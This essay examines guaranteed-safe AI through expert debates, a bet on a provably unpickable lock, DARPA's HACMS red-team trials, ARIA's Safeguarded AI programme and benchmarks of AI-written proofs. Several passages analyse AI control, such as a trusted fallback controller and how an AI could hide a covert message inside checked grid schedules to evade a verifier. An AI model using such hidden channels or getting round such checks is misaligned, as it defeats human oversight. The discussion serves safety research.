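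He also gave a toy example to show why a model of the environment can be much simpler than the system that acts in it. Suppose a developer wants to be sure that nobody can beat a chess program in fewer than a certain number of moves. Human testers can play against it, but they will miss strategies that don't occur to them. The developer could instead train a second network to predict the rules of chess, which is far easier than learning to play well. The developer would then estimate how often this network gets the rules wrong and prove that the program can't lose that quickly under the learned rules.

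Skalse admitted that the program might exploit errors in the learned rules. An error rate of one in a million describes typical positions, but a capable system may search for unusual ones, where errors could be more common.

By the end of the exchange, the critic accepted that checking outputs improves safety where people already have the tools to do it, as with bridges and some software. The critic and Skalse still disagreed about whether there are interesting cases where conventional tools fail and a purpose-built world model would succeed. As an example, Skalse suggested a detailed model of the human body, which could show whether a new chemical is safe to swallow. He thought AI tools might make such a model possible fairly soon.

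The critic's argument is persuasive for software that could do anything. Skalse's is persuasive for bridges, but engineers already know how to model bridges, so the example gives little support to a new research programme. How much guaranteed-safe AI would add to existing engineering therefore depends a good deal on cases like the human body.

### Dickson's objections

Andrew Dickson, whose 2024 essay on the limits of formal verification prompted much of the later debate, thinks models of the human body are far out of reach. He argues first that proofs are about symbols, not the world. Engineers used formal verification to check software on the lander that put the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Their guarantee covered bugs in the code but didn't extend to the landing. About half of Mars missions have failed, and an analysis Dickson cites attributes about a fifth of the risk of failure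 to software. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate to about 40%.

His second objection is that living things are too complex to model. The most advanced cell simulation he found, from 2022, covered 20 minutes in the life of an unusually simple cell, whereas a human body has about 36 trillion cells. A third difficulty is that even a perfect model needs accurate data about the starting conditions. Researchers at Google spent years mapping about a millionth of a human brain, which produced 1.4 petabytes of data.

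Omohundro replied that one can often prove limits on a system without simulating it, and gave the example of a weight on a spring. If the weight has mass m, speed v and distance x from its resting point, and the spring has stiffness k, then without friction its total energy

E = ½mv² + ½kx²

never changes. The first term can't be negative, so x can never exceed √(2E/k). With a stiffness of 100 newtons per metre and an energy of at most 2 joules, for instance, the weight always stays within 20 centimetres of its resting point. The engineer doesn't need to know where the weight started or how fast it was moving.

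This answers the third objection for systems that have such a law. An adversary changes the problem, because somebody who pushes the weight in time with its swing adds energy. If the attacker can add at most 6 joules, the limit becomes 40 centimetres, but without a known maximum for the added energy, we can't prove any limit. A commenter doubted that neural networks or minds obey any law as neat as the conservation of energy. Omohundro agreed that the detailed behaviour of an intelligent system will be hard to predict, but thought people could still force it to operate within proven constraints.

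He also pointed out that most bridges stand for decades because engineers follow well-tested rules. A computer could check that an AI-generated bridge design follows those rules. Another commenter objected that the rules work because engineers want the bridge to stand. Somebody who wanted it to collapse could probably follow every rule and still succeed. Omohundro accepted that today's engineering practices probably wouldn't withstand powerful adversaries, and said that people would need to model how an attacker might violate the assumptions behind the rules. Modeling those attacks is a much bigger job than translating existing handbooks into Lean.

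Hatfield-Dodds said in his talk that verifying the safety of DNA would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Omohundro replied that critics had misunderstood the proposal. He said a biosafety board, not the machine, would decide which sequences are safe, and the proof would only have to show that the machine can't make any sequence the board hasn't approved.

The misunderstanding is easy to forgive, since Tegmark and Omohundro had written that design systems would not produce designs "unless they were provably safe for humans". The narrower version, which allows only sequences approved by a board, is much more plausible. It would stop new pathogens that a list of forbidden sequences would miss, though biologists would have to get approval for every new sequence. The board would still have to make the biological judgement. Omohundro thinks even this would be a large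 improvement, because anyone can currently buy a DNA synthesiser for a few thousand dollars with no control over what it makes.

Dickson's last objection applies even to this modest version. A buyer can check a proof about a machine, but can't easily check that the proof describes the machine they receive, which might have a hidden defect or a back door. Dickson concludes that people would have to keep inspecting the machines. Ammann would use tamper-resistant hardware and cryptography that ties each proof to a particular device, but agrees that people would need to be able to trust the hardware itself. Some inspection seems hard to avoid, though inspecting a few components would be more practical than inspecting everything the machine might produce.

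Dickson also argues that if it were remotely practical to prove that a drone can't crash, somebody would have done it by now, because the proof would be worth a great deal of money. Companies do buy proofs when they can get them, as the chip industry shows. Omohundro thinks proofs for systems like drones will appear as AI makes proofs cheaper and attacks more dangerous. But cheaper proofs don't provide better models of drones and weather, so Dickson's argument still has some force.

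### How far caution can replace accuracy

Ammann accepts that no model matches the world perfectly, but thinks critics ask for more accuracy than a guarantee needs. A model can be sound, meaning that everything it implies is true, without being complete. The tank's more cautious certificate relied on such a model, which assumed only that the level rises with probability at most 0.3.

She applies this to viruses. Predicting the course of an infection would require the sort of simulation Dickson describes. But she argues that to guarantee a virus can't infect people, one only has to show that no pairing of a viral protein with a protein on the surface of human cells would let the virus in. This test would also rule out some useful gene therapies, which have to enter cells to work. Ammann says the test is too hard for current methods. It would cover only one route to harm, since a bacterium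 that makes a toxin can kill somebody without entering any cells.

Ammann's answer to the worry that guarantees may hold only for short periods is more convincing. She describes a design in which an advanced controller runs the system and a simpler, trusted one stands by. The verifier only has to show that the trusted controller could still take over and recover, not that the advanced one is safe forever.

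Suppose an AI system is driving a car at 20 metres per second towards a wall 60 metres away, and the trusted controller can brake at 5 metres per second squared. The car then needs 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 metres to stop. If the AI system keeps its speed for one more second, the car will be 40 metres from the wall and can just stop in time. If it keeps its speed for two seconds, the car will hit the wall. The verifier can let the AI system drive for one more second, but must then hand control to the trusted controller, which brakes. The verifier doesn't need a theory of what the AI system is trying to do, but it does rely on the brakes working and the road being dry.

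A subtler danger is that an AI system could hide a message in a solution that passes every check. If a power grid has 1,024 equally acceptable schedules for tomorrow, the choice among them can carry 10 bits, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024. A hundred days of schedules could carry 1,000 bits, enough for a short paragraph of instructions to another system. Ammann would require a proof that the solution is the only correct one, so that the AI system can convey at most one bit, by answering or declining to answer. Where that is too strict, she would limit how much information the choice can carry. A commenter asked what fraction of economically valuable work consists of tasks whose solutions people could prove both correct and unique, and the fraction is probably small.

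Ammann thinks the guaranteed-safe approach suits domains that scientists understand well, such as electricity grids and supply chains. She doesn't expect it to produce safe chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended. She also doesn't present it as a complete solution to the risks of AI. Another researcher who works on guaranteed-safe AI described it in the comments as one imperfect layer of protection among several, and said that if everyone agrees with this, "guaranteed" is the wrong word.

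### Hatfield-Dodds and the lock

Hatfield-Dodds was at the workshop where Dalrymple and colleagues drafted the framework paper, but he declined to be a co-author because he disagreed with many of its central claims. He didn't believe that any of the proposed approaches would guarantee safety, and he thought the paper was uncritical about formal verification and too dismissive of everything else. His background is in software testing, where he maintained Hypothesis, a tool that searches for inputs that make a program break a stated rule. He estimates that about a million developers use it. He would build on current methods by combining experiments with formal verification, using whatever works in practice.

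In his talk he separates four things that people tend to conflate: the properties we want, the specification that is supposed to ensure them, the implementation, and physical reality. He thinks guaranteed-safe AI only moves the difficulty into the world model, and he would rather people spent the time asking directly what could go wrong and why.

He was blunter in the discussion of Ammann's reply. He complained that advocates talk about well-understood domains when they argue that guarantees are feasible, and about the dangers of general AI when they argue that guarantees are necessary. He called the whole programme "vaporware", a term for software that has been announced but not built. The complaint about shifting arguments is fair if one compares Tegmark and Omohundro's claim to have the only path to controllable AI with Ammann's list of suitable domains. He also objected that a real guarantee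 would make it pointless to monitor a system while it runs. This is less convincing, because the guarantee depends on the world model, and the monitor is meant to detect when that model is wrong.

A defender replied that the framework paper was less than a year old, and that projects funded by ARIA and others would serve as tests. The defender added that several researchers in guaranteed-safe AI want to do conceptual work now and build later, when AI tools have improved.

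Hatfield-Dodds said he would love to see a demonstration project, even if it cost him money. In 2024 he had offered to bet up to $10,000 against several of the fourteen projects, and he singled out the unpickable mechanical lock as "a beautifully compact crux for the overall approach". Goldhaber took the bet, risking $1,000 against Hatfield-Dodds's $10,000.

Hatfield-Dodds wins the bet unless, by the end of 2026, somebody has produced a formally verified design for a mechanical lock, a proof that it can't be picked mechanically, and at least three consistent physical copies. If a lock meets these conditions, experts have until the end of 2027 to pick it, perhaps in an open challenge at the hacker conference Defcon. Goldhaber wins if credible attempts fail, and Hatfield-Dodds wins if one succeeds. If nobody makes a credible attempt, or it is unclear whether anybody made the locks, each gives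 half his stake to charity.

Goldhaber asked why a single prototype wouldn't be enough, since it would still be an important experiment. Hatfield-Dodds answered that a lock people can make only once isn't practical, and that a picking contest would need spares in case somebody bent a part. He also required that the design allow at least a thousand different keys and that the pickers see it in advance, because a lock might otherwise survive only because its design was secret. The two agreed on an arbiter from the team that runs LessWrong, the forum where they were talking.

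The two sides of the bet did not define an important term, "picking the lock". A commenter suggested that they agree in advance on what counts. A custom device that opens the lock in a surprising mechanical way probably should, but a robot arm that takes the key from Hatfield-Dodds's pocket and uses it probably shouldn't. Another commenter replied that finding a good definition is a large part of the difficulty of verifying the lock, so it made no sense to settle it before the bet began, and the arbiter should judge whether the definition in the eventual proof was adequate. The first commenter still thought an informal discussion was worthwhile, to make sure both sides had roughly the same thing in mind.

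Both camps can use this small dispute as evidence. It illustrates how people working on a concrete project discover which concept they lack much faster than they would in a general discussion of security. It also shows that they can't finish the project without that concept. A proof would have to specify which tools an attacker may insert, how much force they may apply and whether they may use magnets or vibration, and an attacker could exploit any omission.

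Goldhaber later told Hatfield-Dodds that his estimated chance of winning had fallen below 10%. He had expected at least one relevant project that combined physical and digital security to start within six months, and none had. He didn't concede, because he was unsure how much AI progress alone might achieve. Ignoring the outcomes where both give to charity, he breaks even at these stakes with about a 9% chance of winning, so by his own estimate the bet had become roughly fair at best. The first deadline is at the end of 2026, so the bet is still open.

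His low estimate is weak evidence that such a lock is impossible, because his reason was that nobody had started. It is better evidence about funding and interest. *Provably Safe AI* described the project in 2024, a well-known critic offered good odds against it, and six months later Goldhaber still knew of nobody working on anything similar.

Shane Wighton, an engineer who runs the channel Works By Design, has since built a lock that people call unpickable, though not in the way the bet requires. *The Unpickable Lock* (Vedhathiri, 2026) explains that turning the key moves the whole internal mechanism behind a solid barrier, where tools can't reach it. A pin freezes the mechanism if there is a sudden movement or impact. The idea resembles Omohundro's advice to separate the part of the lock that an attacker can reach from the part that checks the key.

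Vedhathiri mentions no formal proof. In April 2026 professional locksmiths and hobbyists were testing the lock, and experts were suggesting ways to defeat it, such as shaping a blank key from the marks the mechanism leaves on it or applying a strong magnet from outside. However well the lock resists the locksmiths, it won't help Goldhaber unless somebody produces a verified design and makes enough copies before the end of the year. A proof would also have to cover the blank-key attack, and somebody would have to decide whether using a magnet counts as picking.

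## What have the large funded programmes shown?

Goldhaber knew of nobody trying to build a provable lock, but two governments have funded much larger attempts to apply proofs to working machines. DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS) for about four and a half years, and professional hackers attacked what its researchers built. ARIA's Safeguarded AI changed direction before anyone could test its central idea. HACMS is therefore much better evidence about what proofs can do, although its researchers verified conventional software.

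### HACMS and the red team

Attackers often get into a computer through a programming error, such as code that writes past the end of its own memory. Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, who all managed the HACMS programme, explain in *The HACMS program* (2017) that it aimed to show that software built with proofs would be free of many such errors. Some of the programme's researchers developed their methods on an open-source quadcopter. Boeing's engineers then applied the methods to the Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly itself or carry two pilots.

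A red team of attackers had the source code and every design document but could not touch the vehicles. Everyone assumed that the hardware worked correctly. The red team first spent six weeks attacking the unmodified vehicles and found serious weaknesses in all of them. It took over the quadcopter in flight, made it stop responding to its operator and crashed the operator's computer. *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* (Cofer, Gacek and colleagues, 2018) reports that the red team broke into the helicopter within an hour.

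According to DARPA's *HACMS*, a case study, the researchers then rewrote about 80,000 of the 100,000 lines of the quadcopter's software. They proved that the new software never reads or writes memory it shouldn't, and that it discards any message that is malformed or lacks the right credentials. They also proved that every valid message it receives eventually reaches the motor controller, though an attacker can still jam the radio so that messages never arrive. The red team had another six weeks and didn't get in.

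The second phase was a harder test because a real vehicle carries plenty of software that nobody will ever verify, and one weak component can let an attacker take control. Air & Space Forces Magazine describes a demonstration where attackers entered an ordinary quadcopter through its video camera, overwrote the keys that protected its radio link and flew it back to their own base. To prevent this, the HACMS researchers ran seL4 on the computer that communicates with the ground. seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls what other programs can reach. Its developers had proved that it can keep programs in separate partitions from interfering with each other.

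One partition contained the verified software, and the other contained Linux and some unverified camera software. The red team had full administrator rights in the Linux partition, so it could run any code there. During a quadcopter flight it destroyed the camera software, but it could not escape from the partition or disturb the flight. DARPA later repeated the test on the Little Bird with two test pilots on board. In the final phase, the attacks came from a maintenance worker who loaded malware and from a camera that arrived already infected, but neither could make the helicopter leave its permitted area.

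DARPA describes the hackers as "mathematically guaranteed" to stay in their partition. The red team's final report, which Cofer and colleagues quote, more cautiously calls the vehicles "resilient against most forms of attack" and reports no corrupted memory, arithmetic faults or breaches of isolation in the verified components. The helicopter's flight computer still ran an unverified commercial operating system, and most of the tool that assembled the final software was also unverified. The proofs also would not have covered attacks like Rowhammer, which exploit the physics of memory chips. Most of these accounts come from people who ran the programme or worked on it, though DARPA reports that outsiders also failed in a "hack the drone" challenge at Defcon.

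Independent tests of another verified program, CompCert, also found that the proof was reliable and that the failures came from its assumptions. CompCert is a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a processor, and it has a machine-checked proof of correctness. Fisher and colleagues describe how John Regehr, a programming languages researcher, tested it and other compilers with randomly generated programs and reported 325 bugs in total in 2011. Some were in CompCert, but only in a part the proof did not cover and in the model of the hardware. Testing that used about six years of processor time found no wrong translation by the verified part.

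### What the proofs cost, and what they left out

DARPA's *Exhibit R-2A, RDT&E Project Justification* (2015) lists $23.9m for HACMS in the 2014 financial year, $24.0m for 2015 and a request for $34.5m for 2016. These three years total $82.4m, so the whole programme probably cost more than Safeguarded AI's £59m.

The labour figures are more relevant to the order of work. Designing and writing seL4, about 10,000 lines of code, took two person-years. Proving it correct took another 11 person-years and about 480,000 lines of proof, and the team spent nine more on improving its tools. CompCert and its proof took only three person-years. Fisher and colleagues suggest two reasons for the difference. A compiler works in separate stages, so its developer can prove each stage correct on its own. Correctness is also easy to define for a compiler, since the translated program must behave as the original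 does, but a microkernel has no such short definition. Two examples can't show which reason matters more, but a specification can evidently take a lot of work even when nobody disagrees about values.

HACMS also relied on definitions and proofs that already existed. DARPA might not have funded it without seL4 and CompCert, which gave the agency some confidence that the programme could succeed. The proof that seL4 keeps partitions separate uses a form of non-interference, the property Goguen and Meseguer defined in 1982. More than thirty years passed between that definition and the flight tests. This supports the view that clarification has to come first, though the definition came from computer security rather than a general theory of agents.

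The researchers did not have to define harm. Cofer and colleagues assumed that an authorised user may give the aircraft any command, including one that crashes it, because they thought it would be a mistake to limit in advance what a legitimate military operator may do. The main guarantees therefore concern who gives the orders. If an AI system with valid credentials flew the helicopter into a building, it would violate none of these guarantees.

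The exception is a monitor the team added in the final phase, which overrides any other software that would take the vehicle out of a defined area. It works much like a gatekeeper, because it restricts the vehicle regardless of who or what gave the command. However, its specification is only a boundary on a map, and the building might be inside that boundary.

### How far the methods spread

Fisher and colleagues hoped that military buyers would demand proofs, that their suppliers would learn to produce them, and that the same companies would then use these skills on products such as pacemakers. Some of this has begun. DARPA has since applied the tools to satellites and self-driving convoy trucks. It also reports that they have reached parts of the US government and of the defence and commercial industries, but gives no figures. Fisher writes in *DARPA's HACMS Program* that the programme's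 success led to a clause in a US defence act directing the Department of Defense to study these methods, which is a much weaker requirement than having to buy software that comes with proofs. According to Trustworthy Systems' *SMACCM*, the project ended in April 2017, and in December 2023 DARPA chose HACMS as its most impactful programme after ten years.

Several obstacles remained after the flights. A 2006 study estimated that the world had fewer than 5,000 experts in formal methods. Verification also delays products, and most companies have little reason to accept the delay because they rarely pay for the damage their bugs cause. Less demanding methods fit more easily into ordinary work. Facebook's tool Infer checks each change to the company's mobile apps in under ten minutes, but it proves only that the code is free of two common kinds of error.

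In her revised thesis for Safeguarded AI, Ammann credits HACMS with showing that verified security was possible in principle, but adds that proof effort has scaled poorly with system size. The demonstration thus persuaded officials that the method worked, but did not reduce the effort enough for most developers to use it. This is only modest support for the hope that a working example will lead regulators to require proofs. They might still do so if AI reduces the effort, as ARIA is now betting it will.

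### The original plan for Safeguarded AI

In his original thesis of February 2024, Dalrymple promised to demonstrate, in at least one narrow domain, that an AI system under a gatekeeper could beat existing practice on both performance and robustness. Full use of the system in that domain would have to be worth billions of pounds. Dalrymple also assigned each of the programme's three technical areas a sceptical objection to refute.

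| Technical area | Objection to refute | Planned demonstration | Position in May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaffolding, now called Tooling | Nobody can formally specify safety in the real world | A tool that lets experts without mathematical training build models and specifications | Fully funded, and larger than planned |
| Machine learning | Training AI that provably meets a specification would not be competitive | A trained controller, in simulation, that has proved safety bounds and outperforms uncertified ones | Cancelled |
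| Applications | Nobody would use such a system | An organisation that relies on one in its actual operations | Second round on physical systems dropped, with cybersecurity in its place |

The £18m for machine learning left about £41m of the budget for tooling, applications and everything else. The tooling money would go to theorists, software companies and social scientists. The applications area would start with many small, part-time projects and end with two to four full teams.

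Dalrymple said an early demonstration should be in a domain that scientists already understand, that is predictable in principle, and that has an existing method to compare against. These are sensible conditions for an engineering test, but they remove most of the conceptual difficulty. Even complete success in balancing a power grid would have been little evidence that anyone can specify harm for a general-purpose assistant.

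The thesis also used a simple game to explain how a demonstration could change world politics. In the game, rival countries and companies consider an agreement to use superhuman AI only inside systems with quantitative safety guarantees, until those systems can protect people from any AI that escapes control. Their willingness depends on how long they expect this to take and how much money the guaranteed systems would earn in the meantime. If they expect it to take more than about 25 years, nobody wants the agreement. If they expect 14 to 25 years, everyone would gain from it, but each would gain more by cheating. If they expect less than 14 years, each is willing to keep the agreement as long as the others do.

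Dalrymple supposed that people then expected guaranteed-safe AI to take 30 years of research and earn about 3% of what unconstrained AI would. He thought a successful programme would change these expectations to 13 years and 6%, which would be enough to make cooperation rational. These numbers were assumptions, and much of the demonstration's intended value depended on them. A better-run power grid would be useful in any case, but it would reduce the risk from AI far more if it changed what governments and companies were willing to agree to.

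### How ARIA changed the programme

ARIA gave up much of this plan within about six months, starting with the £18m award. In the November 2025 interview that ARIA published, Dalrymple recalled telling Ammann and ARIA's chief technology officer that he would probably choose none of the applicants. The technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple had not realised this was possible so close to the deadline, but he quickly agreed, and so did the chief executive.

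Dalrymple explained the cancellation by saying that general AI models would soon supply many of the capabilities anyway. Weak applicants may also have been a factor, since the original thesis had listed as an open question whether strong enough teams would come forward in the UK. ARIA stopped the selection before the deadline, so it was not judging finished work.

Early in 2026, ARIA dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems, though it let the first-round teams finish and considered extending a few of them. The reason it gave was mainly about how companies release AI, not about supply chains or power grids. The demonstration was meant to promote a safer way of releasing AI than the general-purpose chat interface, and that aim made most sense if companies might keep high-risk models off the open market. ARIA says on its programme page that rapid progress has falsified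 that hypothesis.

Dalrymple then decided to become the programme's technical adviser, and Ammann, who had helped run it since before its launch, succeeded him as director. ARIA did not change the tooling teams' contracts or objectives. ARIA's new chief executive was Kathleen Fisher, one of the managers of HACMS.

By May 2026 the programme had scaled back its original political aim. Ammann writes in the revised thesis that timely international consensus on a gatekeeper workflow has "become less likely", so the programme will try to make society more resilient instead. She still hopes that working examples will change what engineers and regulators believe is achievable, but she now lists this as one of three ways the programme could have an impact. The other two are the direct value of the verified systems and other people's use of the tools after the programme ends.

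Cybersecurity suits these aims because software can change quickly and AI is making attacks easier. Dalrymple's leading idea in November was a formally verified firewall for connections between pieces of critical infrastructure. Power grids, water systems and air traffic control once used dedicated wires for these connections but now often use the internet. He also expected AI companies to train their models on the programme's tools, because a model can't pass a proof checker with code that works only on the test cases.

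### What the programme has delivered so far

ARIA asked the first-round application teams to find out what potential users needed and to draft models and specifications by hand before the programme's own tools were ready. The HASH-led team on pharmaceutical supply chains has done roughly this. It has conducted interviews, built mathematical models, and identified and validated what it considers the most promising uses of Safeguarded AI, which it is now building and testing with industrial partners. This is evidence that a small team can describe a real industry mathematically and interest companies in the result. But it doesn't show that the models are accurate enough to support a guarantee, which would require a controller, a proof and a comparison with what happens in an actual supply chain.

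The next test will probably come from the cybersecurity projects. In a call that closed on 1 July 2026, ARIA asked for the most ambitious security-critical systems that teams could verify with current AI and formal methods. The call had one track for building and verifying components and another for attacking them. ARIA is right to fund attackers, because the red team's attacks are a large part of why people believe the claims about HACMS.

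The schedule is tight, however. Safeguarded AI ends in late 2027, so a team that started on the day the call closed would have 18 months. The HACMS red team received the rebuilt quadcopter after 16 months, but its attack from inside the Linux partition came only in the second phase, and the researchers already had seL4. The new teams can also start from seL4 and other verified software, but to verify something much larger in the same time, they will need AI to do much of the proving.

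### Is ARIA's theory work conceptual clarification?

ARIA's theorists are looking for a common mathematical language, and this work resembles the clarification side's. Engineers describe a chemical process with differential equations, a queue with probabilities and a computer program with discrete steps. Someone who wants to verify a hospital's drug supply may need all three. The language would let people combine such models, state requirements about them and record proofs. The theorists rely heavily on category theory, the branch of mathematics that studies how structures of many kinds fit together.

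The language also has to express two kinds of uncertainty. If an engineer knows that the tank's level rises with probability 0.1 at each step, ordinary probability is enough. If she knows only that this probability is at most 0.3, it could be anything from 0 to 0.3, and she has no basis for calling some values more likely than others. Economists call this Knightian uncertainty. The theorists want rules for combining both kinds when one model feeds into another.

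Agent foundations has contributed to this directly. The original thesis observes that two groups independently found much the same mathematical structure for combining the two kinds of uncertainty. Matteo Mio, Ralph Sarkis and Valeria Vignudelli found it while working on the theory of computer programs, and Kosoy and Appel while working on AI safety. This agreement is a good sign, and the largest demonstration programme had a practical use for the result. Two years later, the revised thesis still requires a framework that covers both kinds of uncertainty.

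So some of ARIA's theory work is conceptual clarification, but it mostly clarifies how to describe systems, not what counts as harming someone. For example, Dalrymple's sample safety specification limits the probability that an AI controller harms somebody who would have been unharmed if the AI had done nothing. In the two-district case, assuming as before that rerouting causes no new blackouts in X, this probability is the 2% chance of a blackout in Y. A limit of 1% would block the rerouting and a limit of 3% would allow it. Under either limit, sparing X a blackout doesn't count in the AI system's favour, and a system that does nothing always meets the specification. The common language would let both engineers state their rules precisely, but they would still have to decide which rule to use and whether doing nothing is the right baseline.

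ARIA leaves that choice to a separate strand, where social scientists study how the people affected by a system could agree on which risks are acceptable and how to trade off different groups' interests. In effect, the programme treats the value of λ as something to negotiate. This seems right for the blackout example, because everybody knows what a blackout is. It would be less useful for a concept like corrigibility, because people can't easily negotiate over a requirement that nobody can yet state.

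Ammann compares the most ambitious version of the common language to Edgar Codd's relational model of 1970, which gave databases a mathematical foundation and led to the query language SQL. The comparison is encouraging about what a good definition can do, but the first commercial SQL database went on sale nine years after Codd's model, in 1979, and Safeguarded AI has only three and a half years for all its work.

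### What each side can infer

Advocates of demonstration can fairly cite HACMS as evidence that proofs can hold on real machines. The guarantees held against skilled attackers who had the source code and a foothold inside the system. The engineers didn't have to verify everything, since they could isolate the unverified software. HACMS does not support the claim that people can guarantee the behaviour of a capable AI system, because its specifications covered memory, credentials and a boundary on a map.

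Advocates of clarification can point out that the engineers built on decades of earlier definitions and still found a microkernel hard to specify. But the same history counts against waiting for a complete theory. To keep the red team inside its partition, the engineers needed one good definition that fitted their problem rather than a general account of security, let alone of agency.

Safeguarded AI supports fewer conclusions. ARIA cancelled the machine-learning award and the second round of physical applications before the work began, so nobody has yet made the comparison the original thesis intended, between a gatekeeper-controlled AI system and an ordinary one. The programme therefore hasn't shown whether guarantees work, and the objections about world models that Dickson and Hatfield-Dodds raised are as open as they were in 2024.

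The assumptions that did fail were about conditions outside the programme. Dalrymple had expected that training the models would require a specialised team, that companies might keep dangerous AI off the open market and that international consensus was realistically possible. These failures weaken the argument that demonstrations should come first because they will persuade governments in time. They weaken the argument for protecting likely targets less, because it doesn't depend on an agreement between rivals. ARIA now relies mainly on this second argument.

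ARIA's decision to move the £18m towards foundations suggests which investments keep their value when AI improves faster than expected. The machine-learning team's work would have lost much of its value, whereas a proof checker becomes more useful as AI systems write more proofs. A good definition might keep its value too, unless AI systems soon learn to produce definitions as readily as proofs. The decision does not show that ARIA favours clarification, because the tooling area Ammann describes includes engineering projects such as databases for proofs, fast checkers and ways for people to review what AI systems produce.

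## Which of the two kinds of work can AI now do?

AI systems have become good at proving that software meets a specification. There is much less evidence that they can choose the right specification, and less still that they can clarify a concept such as corrigibility. This difference affects which work should come first, because a funder has little reason to pay people for work that AI will soon do cheaply.

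### What a proof used to cost

The usual baseline is seL4, the microkernel from HACMS. Trustworthy Systems, the group that built it, puts the whole job at about 25 person-years. The proof covered 7,500 lines of C, and people wrote it by hand, in 200,000 lines. (The larger figure of 480,000 lines in accounts of HACMS comes from a later count.)

Writing the top-level specification took about four person-months, while the proof took 11 person-years. But the two jobs overlapped, since the first stage of the proof led the team to make some 300 changes to the specification, about half of them because of bugs in the algorithms or the design. A later feature altered less than 5% of the code, but repairing the proof took the team about a person-year.

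### What AI can prove, and what people give it

For *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues tested AI on much smaller programs. They assembled 12,504 specifications and had language models write a program for each, with a proof that it meets the specification. One task is to add two binary numbers written as strings of 0s and 1s. The specification requires the output to contain only 0s and 1s and to represent the sum of the inputs. A conventional program checks the model's code and proof, and the model usually gets five attempts.

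Between them, the models solved 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus (a checker for Rust programs) and 27% in Lean. The best single model solved 68%, 31% and 18%.

Bursuc and colleagues also report that AI's success at verifying Dafny programs rose from 68% to 96% in just over a year. These figures come from DafnyBench, an older benchmark that supplies both the program and the specification, so the model only has to add the hints that the checker needs to complete a proof. The 68% was one model's score in June 2024, whereas the 96% counts every task that at least one of several models solved. The best single model scored 89%, which is still a large improvement.

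Other benchmarks give the model less to start with. VeriBench supplies a Python program and its documentation, and the model must produce a Lean version with its own specification and proof. *VerifyThisBench* (2025) supplies only a description in ordinary language.

| Benchmark | What the model receives | What it must write | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DafnyBench | Specification and program | Proof | 89% for the best single model |
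| Vericoding benchmark (Bursuc and colleagues) | Specification | Program and proof | 68% in Dafny, 31% in Verus and 18% in Lean for the best single model |
| VeriBench | Python program and documentation | Specification, program, tests and proof | Claude 3.7 Sonnet's output compiled on 12.5% of tasks |
| *VerifyThisBench* | Description in ordinary language | Specification, program and proof | Under 4% for o3-mini |

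Scores fall steeply as the model has to write more, though part of the fall is because the last two rows come from weaker models and different problems. All these results are at least a year old, so they are weak evidence of what current models can do. They do show that researchers have concentrated on tasks that supply the specification. *P³* (2026) compares its new benchmark, based on real software libraries, with seven others, and only two of the eight require the model to write the specification. *VeriSoftBench* (2026) takes its 500 tasks from real projects, where the relevant definitions are spread over many files, but it also supplies the statement to prove.

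### Whole systems

Researchers have since used AI agents on much larger programs. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) describe verifying xv6, a small operating system for teaching, with the help of Claude Code agents. Its kernel has 6,657 lines of code, slightly fewer than the verified part of seL4. The proof is about 1.6 million lines long and covers the bytes that the processor executes, including when several cores run at once or the power fails. It shows, for example, that if a user types "echo hello world", the machine can print only "hello world" in reply, apart from some listed errors.

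They went from a bare idea to the finished theorem in 102 days. If the two of them did all the human work and worked on nothing else, it took about seven person-months. The seL4 team spent about 20 person-years on its proof and tools, roughly 35 times as much.

That ratio is only a rough guide, because the proofs cover different things. The xv6 proof extends further down into the hardware and handles more concurrent activity, and nobody had designed xv6 to be easy to verify. But the seL4 team proved that every request to the kernel eventually finishes, while the xv6 theorem would hold even for a machine that never prints anything, so Kaashoek and Zeldovich ran the system to check that it does print. They also had 17 years of improvements in tools and theory to draw on, so AI doesn't explain the whole ratio.

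The two researchers laid out the overall plan in detail and were heavily involved in designing the abstractions and specifications. Their instructions to the agents were about three times as long as their paper. But they didn't have to read the 1.6 million lines of proof, because a conventional program had checked them.

Tobias Philipp, who works for the German security company secunet, describes a similar saving in *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026). He reports that agents wrote and verified a collection of security software under his supervision, and that he wrote no code or proofs himself. For one component, six hours of his supervision replaced about six weeks of a junior developer's work. That is a factor of 40, which he reduces to 20 to allow for reviewing and for preparing the agents' instructions. He calls this single comparison only illustrative. For most of the collection, it has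 been proved only that the programs never crash or read memory they shouldn't, not that they compute the right answer.

Theorem Labs' *lf-lean* makes the most striking claim about autonomy. The company says AI translated 97% of the 1,276 statements in a textbook from one proof language to another and proved the translations correct, with no human help beyond the initial set-up. It estimates that the verification alone would have taken two and a half years of human work. These are the company's figures for its own product. The task also suits AI unusually well, because a correct translation must mean the same as the original, so a program could generate all the specifications.

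### What cheap proof leaves for people to do

If AI had cut the work needed for the seL4 team's proof by a factor of 30, which is within Philipp's range, the proof would have taken a little over four person-months, about as long as the top-level specification. With the time spent on the specification unchanged, its share of the combined work would have risen from 3% to almost half.

The same shift applies to trust. In her thesis for Safeguarded AI, Ammann writes that as proof scales up, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". People can stop reading proofs, but they still have to read the statement being proved and check that it is the one they wanted.

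Philipp gives a case where it wasn't. FrodoKEM is a method that lets two computers agree on a secret key and is meant to withstand quantum computers. An agent wrote a routine that packs a message into a list of numbers, with two bits in each number. Two bits is right for the smallest version of FrodoKEM but wrong for the larger ones. The prover accepted the program because the specification required only that it run without errors and didn't include the number of bits to pack. The program also passed the official test examples for the smallest version, and only the examples for the larger versions revealed the mistake.

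A second mistake lasted longer. When the agent wrote software for SSH remote logins, it combined two of the ingredients of the encryption keys in the wrong order. Every proof succeeded, and the initial exchange with another computer appeared to work. The first encrypted message then failed because the other computer was running OpenSSH, which other people had written using the correct order. If the same agent had written the software for both ends, both programs might well have used the same wrong order and worked together despite the mistake.

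In both cases, someone outside the project had already worked out the right answer. A power company verifying a controller can similarly compare the controller's behaviour with decades of operating records. Nobody has a comparable reference for checking that a general-purpose assistant does not harm people.

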